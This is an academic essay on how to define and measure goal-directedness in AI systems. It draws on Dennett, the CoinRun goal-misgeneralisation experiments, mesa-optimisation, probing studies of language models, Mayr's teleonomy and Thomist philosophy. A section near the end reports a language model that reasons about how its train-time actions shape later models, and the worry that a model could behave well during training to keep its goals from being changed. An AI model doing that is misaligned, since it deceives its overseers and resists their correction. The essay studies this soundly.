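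## Behavioural definitions of a goal-directed AI, and the comparison with feedback

We can find out what the agent in the coin game is pursuing by seeing which goal best predicts what it does. Once the coin moves, the agent usually still runs to the far right, so the goal of reaching the far right predicts its behaviour better than the goal of reaching the coin. We don't have to look inside the network or know who made it. Since 2018 AI researchers have proposed several behavioural definitions of this kind, which depend only on what a system does or would do.

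### The intentional stance

Most of these definitions go back to the American philosopher Daniel Dennett, whose *True Believers* (1981) describes three strategies for predicting what a thing will do. From the physical stance, we use the thing's materials and the laws of physics. From the design stance, we ignore the materials and assume that the thing will work as designed. Almost anyone can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it contains springs or a battery. From the intentional stance, we treat the thing as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, then predict that it will do whatever serves those wants in light of those beliefs. A chess player usually has many legal moves but perhaps half a dozen good ones, so assuming that she wants to win rules out most of the legal moves.

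For Dennett, to have beliefs and desires is simply to be a system whose behaviour this strategy reliably predicts. One objection is that the strategy seems to work on everything. We could say that a lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, and it does stay there. Dennett answers that we already knew the lectern would stay put and chose its desires to match, so the strategy gives us no new predictions.

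Another objection is that whether a thing has goals would then depend on how clever the observer is. Martians who could calculate the path of every particle on Wall Street would not need to think of stockbrokers as wanting anything. Dennett replies that they would still miss what some of a broker's actions have in common. A broker can order 500 shares of General Motors with many different movements of his fingers or vocal cords, all with the same effect on the market, and only someone who sees these movements as ways of placing an order can see what they share. Sommerhoff's rat, which swam through a maze it had learned to run, is a similar case. We can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but Dennett insists that the facts about how well it works are "perfectly objective".

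Dennett thinks a thermostat only just qualifies. We can say that it turns off the boiler when it believes the room is warm enough, but nothing in it is specifically about heat, since the same mechanism, connected to other equipment, could control the water in a tank or the speed of a train. If we gave it an eye for shivering people, enough geography to work out that Winnipeg is cold in December, and the job of buying its own fuel, it would be much harder to use for anything except heating. He sees no point along this scale at which real beliefs suddenly begin.

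### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned the intentional stance into a calculation. They describe the same system in two ways. As a device, it follows a rule that links inputs to outputs, such as "if there is a wall ahead, turn right". As an agent, it has a goal and usually takes the best action for reaching it. A computer calculates how probable the system's behaviour would be if it were a device, averaging over many possible rules, and how probable it would be if it were an agent, averaging over several possible goals. If we call these probabilities *D* and *A*, and consider both descriptions equally likely to begin with, then Bayes' rule gives:

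probability that the system is an agent = *A* / (*A* + *D*)

They tried this on a triangle moving through a simulated maze that contained four coloured balloons. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, its path was about 940 times more probable for an agent than for a device. When it ran in circles, the path was more than a hundred million times more probable for a device. Following the walls also counted as a device's behaviour, although one could describe the triangle as wanting to avoid walls. A triangle that took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, when 36 would have been enough, still counted as an agent, because the balloon was hard to reach by accident. A triangle that headed for one balloon and then turned toward another counted as an agent if the calculation allowed for occasional changes of goal, and as a device if it did not.

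A thrown stone fits the device description better. Newton's laws explain why it follows a parabola, and saying that it wants to reach the ground does not. Orseau and colleagues put the thermostat on the borderline, because its rule and its goal are about equally simple to state. The network that proposed moves for AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, is at the other extreme. Described as a device, it is a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, but saying that it wants to win takes only a few words.

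Orseau and colleagues call the resulting probability subjective because it depends on what the observer assumes beforehand. It also depends on which goals are on the list. If the only goal listed for the coin game were reaching the coin, an agent that ran past the coin might well be classified as a device.

### Whether a system would adapt

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues object in *Discovering Agents* (2022) that this calculation considers only what a system actually does. A rock that happens to fit a pipe stops the water as well as something that was trying to stop it. They propose that an agent is a system that would change its policy, the rule by which it chooses actions, if its actions affected the world differently. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price, whereas the rock would not adjust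 to a wider pipe.

In their main example, a mouse stands on the middle one of three squares. The cheese is on the right nine times in ten. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it chooses only three times in four and otherwise slips the opposite way. If it chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and if it chooses left, with probability 0.3. If the ice gets worse and the mouse slips three times in four, the two probabilities change places, so a mouse that is after the cheese should start choosing left, even though the cheese is still usually on the right. It can do this only if it has found out about the ice, perhaps by trying many times. A mouse that fails to adapt may therefore still be after the cheese but not know that the ice has changed.

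If someone replaces a room's heater with a cooler, the thermostat will still switch the cooler on whenever the room is cold. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat by itself is not an agent, but that the thermostat together with the process that created it is, because its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler. Kenton and colleagues take the same view of most game-playing networks, which stop changing when training ends and would need retraining to adopt a new policy.

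The thrush resembles the thermostat in this respect. If winters became mild in the north and harsh in Central America, a young thrush would probably still fly south in its first autumn, but the lineage would adapt over many generations as selection favoured birds that stayed. If we count selection as a process of creation, the thrush together with its ancestry passes the test. Mayr and Ayala both deny that evolution has a target, which is some reason to think the test is too permissive about creation processes.

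Under the test, the training process and the network in the coin game together count as an agent directed at the coin, because training would probably have produced a network that went to the coins if the trainers had put them in many different places. The finished network, which runs to the far right, does not count as an agent. This is awkward because the unintended goal that worries alignment researchers belongs to the finished network. Language models are less of a problem, because a user can tell one that an action now has a different effect, and it may change its plan without retraining.

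### Scoring how well a goal predicts behaviour

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, went back to prediction but replaced the choice between agent and device with a score. They begin with a utility function, which gives each outcome a number according to how well it satisfies some supposed goal. For a mouse that wants cheese, getting the cheese might count as +1 and missing it as −1. They then imagine predictors that assume the mouse pursues this goal with a certain level of success and is otherwise as random as possible. The score is the amount by which the best of these predictors does better than chance:

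score = max over *q* of the average of Σ [ln *q*(choice) − ln(1/*n*)]

Here *q*(choice) is the probability that a predictor gave to the option the system took, *n* is the number of options, and ln is the natural logarithm. The sum (Σ) covers all the system's choices, and the maximum is over the levels of success.

Suppose the mouse chooses once between left and right, and goes toward the cheese with probability *p*. The best predictor assigns the same probability to that choice, so the score is *p* ln *p* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*) + ln 2.

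| How often the mouse goes toward the cheese | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 0 + 0.693 | 0.69 |
| Nine times in ten | −0.325 + 0.693 | 0.37 |
| Eight times in ten | −0.500 + 0.693 | 0.19 |
| Half the time | −0.693 + 0.693 | 0 |
| Never | 0 + 0.693 | 0.69 |

One wrong turn in ten lowers the mouse's score by nearly half, because no particular turn can now be predicted with certainty. Scores add up over repeated choices. If a mouse never errs, each turn is twice as probable under the best predictor as under chance, so ten turns in a row are 1,024 times as probable. MacDermott and colleagues therefore interpret the score as the amount of evidence that behaviour is goal-directed and not random. A system also scores 0 for any outcome it cannot affect.

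In the last row of the table, a mouse that always avoids the cheese scores as high as one that always finds it. MacDermott and colleagues point out that neither result is likely to be an accident. Anyone who finds the equal scores counterintuitive can put a minus sign in front of the score when a system does worse than chance.

If nobody knows an agent's goal, a computer can search for the utility function with the highest score. MacDermott and colleagues tried this on a simulated agent that had to reach a goal area without falling off a cliff. When they enlarged the area from one square to four, the agent's score for the goal they had set fell from 37.8 to 18.9, since a larger target is easier to hit by chance. The best goal the search found scored between 32 and 36 throughout. The agent always headed for the nearest squares of the area, so a utility function that rewarded only those squares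 predicted its path better than the one it was built to satisfy.

In the training levels of the coin game, reaching the coin and reaching the far right of the level would get exactly the same score as goals, and only moving the coin would separate them. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that their score applies only to the conditions in which it is measured, and suggest that changing those conditions, as Kenton and colleagues do, might distinguish true goals from spurious ones. They also warn that any system without randomness gets the maximum score for the "goal" of doing whatever it does, so we would learn little by scoring a language model on the text it produces.

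### Whether language models use the abilities they have

A mouse with a poor sense of smell may want the cheese as much as any other mouse and still get a low score. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate effort from ability. They define goal-directedness as the tendency to use one's resources and abilities to achieve a given goal, and measure it as:

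(*R* − *R*₀) / (*R*ₘ − *R*₀)

*R* is the model's average result, *R*₀ is the average result of acting at random, and *R*ₘ is the best result the model's abilities allow. Suppose the task is to build a tall tower from two blocks. Choosing blocks at random gives a tower of 15 centimetres on average. The model measures blocks well enough to build one of 17 but builds one of 16, so it scores 0.5. A model that measured too badly to build anything higher than 16 would score 1 for the same tower.

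The experiments used three, four or five simulated blocks. A model could measure the blocks any number of times, but each measurement had some random error. In one task, the model had to build the highest possible two-block tower. In another, it was given the heights and had to divide the blocks into two towers as nearly equal as possible. A third task also required it to build those towers, while a fifth of its actions went wrong at random and irrelevant passages from Wikipedia sometimes interrupted it. The last task combined all these demands. Everitt and colleagues estimated each model's abilities by testing the component skills separately, such as estimating the height of a single block.

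They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, and most did not make full use of their abilities. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure them again, and started building without doing so. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped somewhat, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made it do worse.

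Much stronger models have since replaced these eight, so the scores are a poor guide to current systems, but the distinction between effort and ability remains useful. GPT-4o, for example, built towers almost perfectly when following instructions but did no better than other models when it also had to plan them, which lowered its score.

Everitt and colleagues measured effort only toward the goal in the prompt. Developers may also have trained the models to be brief or finish promptly, and a model that stops measuring early could be pursuing one of those aims. A low score therefore does not show that a model lacks goals. The agent that runs past the coin would probably get a low score for pursuing the coin, but the score would not show what it was pursuing instead. Arghal and colleagues compared a language model's routes through simulated grids with the best possible routes. The model's performance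 depended on the grid's difficulty, but stayed steady when they altered the grid without making it harder. They too concluded that behavioural tests were not enough.

### Whether the goal is in the eye of the beholder

Rajcic and Søgaard object to these measures with variations on the mouse example. If there is no cheese in the grid, no route is better than any other, so we cannot distinguish a mouse searching for cheese from one wandering about. The same is true if the cheese is replaced by a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it turns. These cases resemble Scheffler's cat at the empty mouse hole. MacDermott and colleagues reasonably answer that a score of 0 means a lack of evidence for a goal, not necessarily the lack of one. If someone puts cheese back in the grid, the two mice will behave differently.

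Rajcic and Søgaard accept that comparing a system's results with its abilities, as Everitt and colleagues do, could in theory deal with such cases. But it would not help with Rajcic and Søgaard's example of a stone that craves cheese but cannot move. The stone's best possible result is the same as the result of acting at random, so the formula divides zero by zero.

Their objection about how finely to specify a goal is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to some cheese may want that piece, any cheese or just an end to its hunger. We can test some of these possibilities by offering it other food, but we can always add another condition to the goal. The agent in the coin game might be heading for the end of the level, for a wall, or to the right. No finite number of tests could rule out every alternative. But often we only need to rule out one, and a few levels with the coin elsewhere are enough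 to show that the agent is not reliably pursuing the coin.

Rajcic and Søgaard also consider two mice in the same grid. If one sees the other walk away from the cheese, it has to work out whether the other is bluffing or has a bad sense of smell. To predict either mouse, we need to know what it expects of the other, and the calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. This is a serious practical problem because AI systems often work alongside people and other AI systems. We may be unable to calculate a score for the mice, but they could still have goals.

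Rajcic and Søgaard therefore conclude that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, reach a similar conclusion about agency in general. To call something an agent, we have to decide where it ends and its surroundings begin, and what counts as meaningfully pursuing a goal. Without a standard for goal pursuit, we could say that a rock has the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. Any behaviour is also consistent with a utility function that values all outcomes equally.

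They are right that no score exists until someone has chosen what to measure and which goals to compare. But Abel and colleagues go too far in calling such choices arbitrary. They mention that one could choose by predictive power, and by that standard the rock's supposed goal is as useless as the lectern's. Dennett's old reply to the charge of subjectivity also still works. Once two people have agreed to compare the coin with the far right as goals, one person's preference for the coin cannot make it the better predictor. Rajcic and Søgaard themselves allow that the measures can be useful if researchers are open about their assumptions.

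### The thermostat under the old and new definitions

In 1943 Rosenblueth and colleagues called behaviour teleological if the remaining distance from a goal controls it, and a thermostat clearly qualifies. Some of the newer definitions include thermostats and others exclude them.

| Definition | Question | Answer for a thermostat |
|---|---|---|
| Rosenblueth and colleagues | Does its distance from a goal control what it does? | Yes |
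| Dennett | Can we predict it by treating it as a rational agent? | Yes, but only just |
| Orseau and colleagues | Is its behaviour more probable for an agent than for a device? | Borderline |
| Kenton and colleagues | Would it act differently if its actions had different effects? | Not by itself, but yes together with its design process |
| MacDermott and colleagues | How much better than chance does a given goal predict it? | By up to 0.69 for each on-or-off decision |
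| Everitt and colleagues | How fully does it use its abilities toward a given goal? | Fully, but it has no way of holding back |

The score of 0.69 assumes that the thermostat always makes the better choice for keeping the room at 20 degrees. One with its switch wired backwards, which heats a hot room and lets a cold one cool, would get the same score because it is just as predictable. The 1943 definition does better here, since the backward thermostat's feedback is positive rather than negative.

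The most important addition is the adaptation test. Suppose a room is at 10 degrees, the dial is set to 20, and someone reverses the connections of the thermostat that corrects half of the error at each step. Each correction now goes the wrong way, so the room cools to 5 degrees and then to −2.5. The thermostat responds to every new temperature, but not to the effect of its own responses, which are making the room colder. A tenant would notice this and switch it off. Engineers could add a second mechanism that checks whether the corrections are working and reverses them if they aren't, which would let the thermostat pass this version of the test. The difference between feedback and adaptation is therefore not absolute, and Kenton and colleagues allow that their definition may be an elaboration of the cybernetic one.

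Most of the newer definitions also allow for degrees of goal-directedness, although Kenton and colleagues divide systems into agents and non-agents. With the methods of Orseau and colleagues and MacDermott and colleagues, we can also compare supposed goals by measuring how well each predicts the behaviour. Rosenblueth and colleagues spoke of the final state "interpreted as the purpose", but gave no method for choosing between two interpretations that both fit. Like them, the newer researchers ignore what a system is made of and how it works inside, which lets them compare mice with software. Somebody must still decide which goals or outcomes to consider, even when a computer then searches for the goal that fits best.

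Feedback is not necessary for goal-directedness in this sense. A mouse that sees the cheese and makes a single turn toward it gets the full score without correcting anything. An AI system might send one email to achieve some result and never learn what happened. It passes the adaptation test if it would have written something else had it expected a different effect. An exact copy of its network that came about by chance would behave the same way and get the same predictive score, so the score does not depend on any earlier feedback from training, when the network was adjusted according to the rewards its actions brought. In practice, a system with a long task in changing conditions will nearly always need feedback to succeed, because feedback lets it adjust to those changes, as the light sensor let the robot cope with larger wheels.

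Feedback is also not sufficient, at least for the kind of goal-directedness that worries alignment researchers. To pursue instrumental goals such as acquiring resources, a system has to choose among different means according to their likely effects, whereas an ordinary thermostat can only switch the heating on or off. Its feedback may give it a high predictive score, but gives us no reason to expect it to pursue instrumental goals.

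The agent in the coin game probably uses feedback, since it sees the screen after every move and can adjust its next one. But we can't tell from this whether it is reducing its distance from the coin or from the far right. We need to know its goal before we can identify the error that controls its behaviour.

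## Goals inside a trained model, and the comparison with Mayr's program

Because behaviour often fits more than one goal, some researchers look for the goal inside the system. On an internal definition, a system has a goal only if something in it represents or encodes that goal and guides what it does. Two systems could then behave identically even though only one of them has a goal.

### Search inside a trained network

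Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, gave the definition of a goal that most later discussion in AI alignment starts from. They distinguish a system's "purpose", which is what someone or something optimised it to do, from its "goal", which is what the system itself optimises for. Every AI system has a purpose, but it has a goal only if it searches through possible actions or plans for those that score well on an objective explicitly represented within it. A bottle cap has a purpose, since its designer searched for a way to keep water in a bottle, but it has no goal because it does no searching itself.

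Training is also a search for good settings of a network's weights, the numbers that determine how strongly each of its units affects the others. Hubinger and colleagues pointed out that this search might find a network that itself searches, which they called a mesa-optimiser. Such a network would have its own objective, which no programmer had chosen and which had merely produced good results in training. Suppose an agent learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. Its objective might be to reach doors or to reach red things. If someone paints the doors blue and leaves other red objects in the maze, an agent with the second objective will skilfully find its way to those objects instead of the doors.

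Why would training produce a network that searches, when it could produce one with good habits? For tic-tac-toe, Hubinger and colleagues think it would not, because a few simple rules are enough to play perfectly. Chess has far too many positions for that. They give a rough model of the difference. Suppose training can do a total amount of work *P*, spread over *N* kinds of situation that each require different behaviour. Building a network that can do an amount of searching *x* for itself costs training *f*(*x*), but the network can then use all of *x* in whatever situation it meets. The total for each situation is:

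(*P* − *f*(*x*)) / *N* + *x*

If *P* is 100 and a network that can contribute 5 costs 40 to build, the totals are as follows.

| Kinds of situation | Habits only | With a network that searches |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 35 |
| 8 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| 20 | 5 | 8 |

Searching is worthwhile only when there are many situations. The model leaves out whether training can produce a network that searches by making small improvements, and half of a search procedure may be useless. In 2019 Hubinger and colleagues expected learned search mainly in systems more advanced than those of the time. They also admitted that nobody had a precise general definition of an optimiser, which made it hard to tell whether a given network was one.

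### The coin experiment

Two years later, Langosco and colleagues ran their coin experiment in CoinRun, a game that generates a new level each time. The agent's only input is the pixels on the screen, and it receives a reward of 10 for touching the coin and nothing for anything else. In training, the coin always lay beside the wall at the right-hand end of the level, and touching it ended the level. The researchers then moved the coin to random places without further training, and the agent generally ran past the coin.

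The researchers repeated the training from different random starting points and got the same behaviour. This regularity weakens the suggestion that the agent's tendency is a chance result, like a sixth finger.

The failure is easy to overlook if one only counts coins. A coin in a random place often lies in the agent's path, so an agent that ignores coins still collects many of them. *CoinRun* (2023), a paper named after the game, describes a replication with 100,000 training levels in which the agent got the coin in 59.13% of the changed levels. A baseline agent got it in 55.50%, and the small difference may reflect only the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

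Langosco and colleagues also found a simple remedy. Agents did far better when coins were placed randomly in just 2% of the training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a separate paper, reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level went on to find them wherever they were placed. These results are encouraging for people who know which two goals their training failed to distinguish, but in a less artificial task they may not know.

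Even after the coin had moved, the agent's goal could still have been either the far right or the wall there. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and every time it went through and kept moving right.

The training method also used a second component, called a critic, which estimates how much reward to expect from what is on the screen. Training uses these estimates to adjust the actor, the component that chooses the moves. Although only the coin had been rewarded, a visible coin made no noticeable difference to the critic's estimates, which were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere. When the agent could pass through the wall, the estimate was typically highest just before the agent reached it, yet the actor kept moving the agent right. Anyone who had looked inside the system for an encoded goal would probably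 have picked the critic's estimates, and would have predicted the agent's behaviour wrongly.

### A goal or a habit

The experiment shows that an agent can competently reach the wrong place, but not that it represents that place. Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralisation by behaviour. In a simple grid, they used Orseau and colleagues' calculation, which compares how well a path fits an agent with how well it fits a device. The calculation gave a probability of 0.9999 that a path to the goal's former location was an agent's, the same as for a path to its real location. For a path that had merely stopped working, the probability was 0.07. These figures depend only on the paths, and Langosco and colleagues say their work does not demonstrate learned optimisation.

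A network that moves right by habit, and jumps when something is in the way, would have done everything their agent did. One could test for a difference by building a level where the only route to the far right starts with a long detour to the left. An agent that searches for a route should take the detour, while one that moves right by habit would probably get stuck against an obstacle.

In another of their games, the agent had to collect keys and use them to open chests, and only the chests brought a reward. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys. In levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chests, though half the keys were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the key icons in the corner of the screen, which only showed how many keys it was carrying. This looks more like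 a habit of approaching anything key-shaped than like a plan. But a man who walks into a painted door still wants to go through a door, so the agent might have been searching for keys and misidentifying them.

### Reading a language model's map

Researchers can state a goal in a language model's prompt and then look for traces of it inside the model. Arghal and colleagues gave GPT-OSS-20B, a model from OpenAI, text maps of grids from 7 to 15 squares wide and asked it to reach a goal square one move at a time.

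In some grids, a key opened a door on the way to the goal, and the model succeeded every time. When the researchers removed the door, the model still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and three quarters of its mistaken moves took it toward the key. When two routes were equally short and only one passed the key, the model collected the key about two thirds of the time. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the goal in the prompt conflicted with associations from training, since keys usually mean progress in games.

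They then recorded the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes the text, and trained small classifiers called probes to predict from them what each square contained. The best probe was right about 70% of the time overall. It located the walls imprecisely, but its guesses for the positions of the agent and the goal were on average less than two squares off. A simpler probe, which could only compute weighted sums of the activations, scored 39.1% on grids where the best probe scored 75.7%, so the activations contained the information but not in a form that was easy to read.

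With such a map, researchers can test whether a wrong move was a sensible way to pursue the right goal, given a mistaken picture of the grid. On average, 57.9% of the model's bad moves would have been good ones if the grid had matched the probe's map. This is an advantage over behavioural tests, which would count all these moves against the model.

However, the model's moves fitted the true grid slightly better than they fitted the map in nearly all conditions. If the map guided the model, we would expect the moves to fit the map better. Arghal and colleagues blame the way they forced each position into a single square. When they allowed several candidate squares, the fit to the map improved and exceeded the fit to the true grid, but allowing more squares also makes more moves count as correct.

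Another probe predicted the model's next ten moves at once. It predicted the first move correctly 41.5% of the time from activations recorded before the model reasoned about the problem, and 66.5% from those recorded afterwards, compared with 25% by chance. Before reasoning, it predicted all of the first five moves correctly 7.3% of the time, compared with about 0.1% by chance. So the model seems to have at least a rough plan before it reasons, though afterwards its activations mainly encode information about the next few moves.

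A probe can find information that the model never uses, so Arghal and colleagues tested whether the model used it by replacing activations with ones from grids in which the agent or the goal had moved. The model's choices changed only when they replaced activations in every layer at once, and only at the text describing the grid or immediately before the answer. Replacing them in a single layer at the kind of position where the probes worked had no effect. They acknowledge that they have not established a causal link, and they studied one model in a simple, fully observable world.

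A further difficulty is that better probes alone would not identify the model's goal. The activations carry information about where the goal square is, but also about the walls, which the model is not trying to reach. Arghal and colleagues rely on the prompt and on where the model goes to identify the goal. Their findings therefore support the claim that the model acts on an internal map of its surroundings more strongly than the claim that they have found its goal.

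### Whether goals are in the weights at all

Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that there is usually anything to find. They argue that many different mechanisms could direct a system toward cheese, so a probe that recognises one may miss the others. They add that a goal can depend on things outside the system. A mouse may be searching for cheese while registering only that it wants something yellow, and an astronaut travelling to the Evening Star is travelling to Venus even if she doesn't know it.

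To support this, Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two artificial sorting tasks, and then trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance, and they conclude that goals "are not directly encoded".

This conclusion is much broader than the result. The networks sorted points into two groups and pursued no goal, so the experiment tested only whether one can recover a task from raw weights. The failure may also be due to the classifiers, as Rajcic and Søgaard partly concede. Arghal and colleagues recovered a good deal from one model's activations. A general goal detector is harder to build because many mechanisms can produce the same goal, but a researcher could still find the mechanism in a particular network.

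The yellow cheese example is a better argument. If every yellow thing in the mouse's world is cheese, nothing inside the mouse determines whether its goal is cheese or yellowness. Similarly, in the coin example, the network might have contained a mechanism during training that responded to "the place where levels end". Even someone who understood that mechanism completely would need to know how it would respond to other levels before calling it a representation of the coin, the wall or the far right.

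Rajcic and Søgaard add that animals may manage without represented goals. In one experiment they cite, cells in mice tracked the animal's progress through a task, regardless of the task's goal. An agent could perhaps be reliably directed in this way without any internal representation of its goal.

### A model that considers its own training

The coin agent could not have represented what its trainers wanted, but a recent language model sometimes does. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) describes a model from the Chinese company Zhipu, known abroad as Z.ai. While reading transcripts of standard tests for Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems, Højmark and Newman noticed that the model occasionally reasoned about how its actions might change later models. For example, it would consider that if it misbehaved now, training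 might reinforce the misbehaviour and make it more common. It also considered what kind of agent it wanted to be when deciding how to act. Nobody had prompted it to do this, and the tests did not mention training.

In these transcripts, the model appeared to believe that it was protecting the goals its developers intended. Højmark and Newman worry that a model with bad goals could use the same reasoning. It could behave well during training so that training would not change its goals, and then pursue them afterwards.

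The model describes a goal, predicts what would change it and weighs its present action accordingly, which is quite different from running right. Its reasoning therefore has the structure that Hubinger and colleagues were looking for, in plain English. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, though, because written reasoning is also output that training has shaped. TechNode's *Z.ai launches GLM-5.3 with claimed 50% gain on coding benchmark* (2026) reports that the model has the same base as its predecessor and that Z.ai credits the model's improvements to later training. Højmark and Newman's best guess is that the reasoning grew out of reinforcement learning, in which the model had come to speculate at length about what would earn a reward.

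OpenAI researchers found that such speculation, which they call metagaming, made it hard to tell even whether one of their models thought it was in training. It must be at least as hard to tell which goals a model is protecting. The model may stably aim to be what its developers want, or it may have learned that passages of this sort tend to precede good scores. To distinguish the two, one would have to check whether the model keeps to the aim when the passages are missing or when doing so lowers its reward.

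### Weights as a program

Mayr required a program to be material and to exist before the process it controls. A network's weights meet both conditions, since they are physical states of memory chips and, in the coin game, were fixed before the first changed level began. They are also specific, which Mayr thought distinguished programs from the laws governing uranium. Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, imagine a network with about 150,000 weighted connections that assesses people's credit. Trained on other data, the same network could have predicted their politics or favourite films.

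By 1992 Mayr would have called such a network only analogous to a teleonomic system, because people made it, but his definition does not exclude it.

Mayr also wrote that a program contains a blueprint of its goal. If he meant a representation of the end state, the coin agent's weights may not qualify, since they may contain only dispositions to move right and jump. The thrush's program may not qualify either, if it amounts to flying in one direction while the days are short. Mayr counted the thrush without asking how its program was written. In practice, he required a program that reliably leads to the result, which dispositions can do.

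Hubinger and colleagues do not think dispositions are enough for a system to have a goal. They say that most organisms, such as plants, are not trying to achieve anything and merely follow rules that evolution selected. Mayr treats the growth of an organism from a fertilised egg as a central case of a goal-directed process. A growing oak is therefore teleonomic for Mayr but has no goal as Hubinger and colleagues define it. They would attribute a goal to a network that searched for good plans, and Mayr would probably have classed its planning as purposive behaviour, like the lions' hunt. Defining goals by search at least gives an account of what such planning might consist of.

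### Selection, breeding or programming

Nobody wrote an instruction to run right. As Cappelen and Dever describe the usual procedure, the programmers give the network an input, score its output, calculate which small changes to the weights would have improved the score, and make those changes, then repeat the process with other inputs. The trainers choose the examples and the scoring, and this procedure determines the weights.

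Training resembles natural selection in that the weights are as they are because of what earlier versions of them did. Langosco and colleagues point out that evolution, too, produced creatures that pursue something other than what it selected for, such as people, who care more about food and love than about having as many descendants as possible.

In other ways, training is unlike natural selection. Selection works on a population of variants that arise by chance, while training usually adjusts a single network in a calculated direction. The trainers also decide what counts as success, which makes training closer to breeding peacocks for their looks. Evolution selects DNA, which shapes a brain only indirectly, whereas training sets the network's weights directly. Hubinger and colleagues think this difference matters. A genome has to describe a brain compactly, and a search procedure is a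 compact way to produce complicated behaviour, so evolution may have favoured search more strongly than training does. They offer the comparison with evolution only as an analogy, and it would be unwise to infer from the human case that trained networks must have inner objectives.

None of this affects whether the agent's behaviour is teleonomic, since Mayr's definition does not depend on where a program came from. For the same reason, we can use the definition to attribute a goal to the coin agent, but not to judge that the goal is the wrong one. Under a selected-effect theory, running right at least has the function of getting coins, because that behaviour became established by leading to them.

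### A prompt as the gap in an open program

Mayr's open programs have gaps that experience fills, as when a gosling learns which animal to follow. A language model with fixed weights fits this description fairly well when it is told to "reach the goal square". Training gives the model a general tendency to do what the prompt asks, and the prompt fills in the particular goal. Both the weights and the prompt are in the machine's memory before the first move, as Mayr requires of a program.

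However, the gosling's gap is small. Experience determines only what the bird follows, and the effect lasts a long time. A prompt, by contrast, can set almost any task for a model, and the next conversation can set another. In this respect the prompt is more like the dial on a thermostat, except that the model has to work out the setting from words.

GPT-OSS-20B's detours to useless keys show that the prompt does not always fully determine a model's goal, because tendencies from training can compete with it. The goal that Højmark and Newman describe in GLM-5.3 was not in the prompt at all. Anyone asking what a language model is pursuing therefore has to consider both the weights and the prompt, and Mayr's distinction between closed and open programs helps with this.

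### How far teleonomy goes

Mayr's idea fits the coin agent better than the 1943 definition does. An agent that has learned to get coins and one that has learned to run right can make the same moves and get the same feedback from the screen throughout training. On Mayr's account, they already have different programs, and the difference is physical, so a researcher could look for it before anyone moves a coin. Alignment researchers mean something close to this when they say that a model has learned the wrong goal. Mayr's account also doesn't require that anyone intended the goal or that it be good for anyone.

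But Mayr usually inferred the program from the behaviour, and a researcher who does the same in the coin game learns no more than the behavioural tests already showed. Langosco and colleagues could describe the weights as a program for reaching the far right, rather than the wall, only because they had tested the agent with a permeable wall.

The word "teleonomic" also covers too much. An alignment researcher wants to know whether a model would find another way to its goal if someone blocked the usual one, and whether it would try to stop people from changing the goal. A fixed routine that happens to end in the right place is teleonomic but would do neither. These researchers worry most about a system that compares plans by their likely results, which Mayr would consider purposive behaviour. Teleonomy is therefore a reasonable account of the coin agent's goal, as far as anyone has shown what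 that goal consists of, but an incomplete account of a model that reasons about how to keep its goals.

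## Whether a Thomist must reject the mechanistic accounts

Feedback and programs explain a good deal about thermostats, thrushes and the agent in the coin game, and neither account mentions final causes. Thomists have been writing about cybernetics since the 1940s, and several of them have still kept a large part of what the mechanists say.

### How Thomists have read them

Allers (1949), of Georgetown University, gave Wiener's *Cybernetics* a long and admiring review in *The Thomist*, a Dominican journal. He added an older example of feedback, from the Viennese physiologist Exner. A horse grips its food with its lips. If someone cuts the lips' sensory nerve, the muscles still have their nerve supply, but the horse can hardly feed, because signals from its lips no longer reach the brain.

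Allers concluded that machines resemble organisms much more closely than most people had believed. But in his view, Wiener had only discovered more about the physical conditions of life and thought, and had not reduced either to mechanism. He said the case would be different if a machine could invent a brain, or produce offspring and educate them. He added that feedback also regulates human behaviour, but that people freely choose what kind of behaviour to engage in, which he thought no machine would ever do.

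A Thomist takes a risk in relying on the tests about inventing and reproducing, because an engineer might one day build a machine that passes them. The argument from free choice is closer to Aquinas, but it covers only human purposes. Aquinas denied that animals make choices, so the argument leaves open the possibility that feedback accounts for everything about a thrush's flight. Allers did not discuss final causes in the review, and he thought it was too early to evaluate Wiener's facts philosophically.

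In *La cibernética como lógica de la vida* ("Cybernetics as the Logic of Life"), first given as a lecture to a Spanish medical faculty in 1981, Polo (2002) calls Aristotle's psychology strictly cybernetic. He starts from Aristotle's distinction between two kinds of activity. A man who stops building a house halfway has not reached his end, but a man looking at a tree has already seen it, even if he is interrupted. Polo holds that the activities of living things are like seeing. He thinks cybernetics relies on the same distinction when it separates a system's states of equilibrium from the movements of its parts. Feedback controls how the system passes from one equilibrium to another. Living things have the distinction by nature, and engineers have reproduced it in cybernetic machines.

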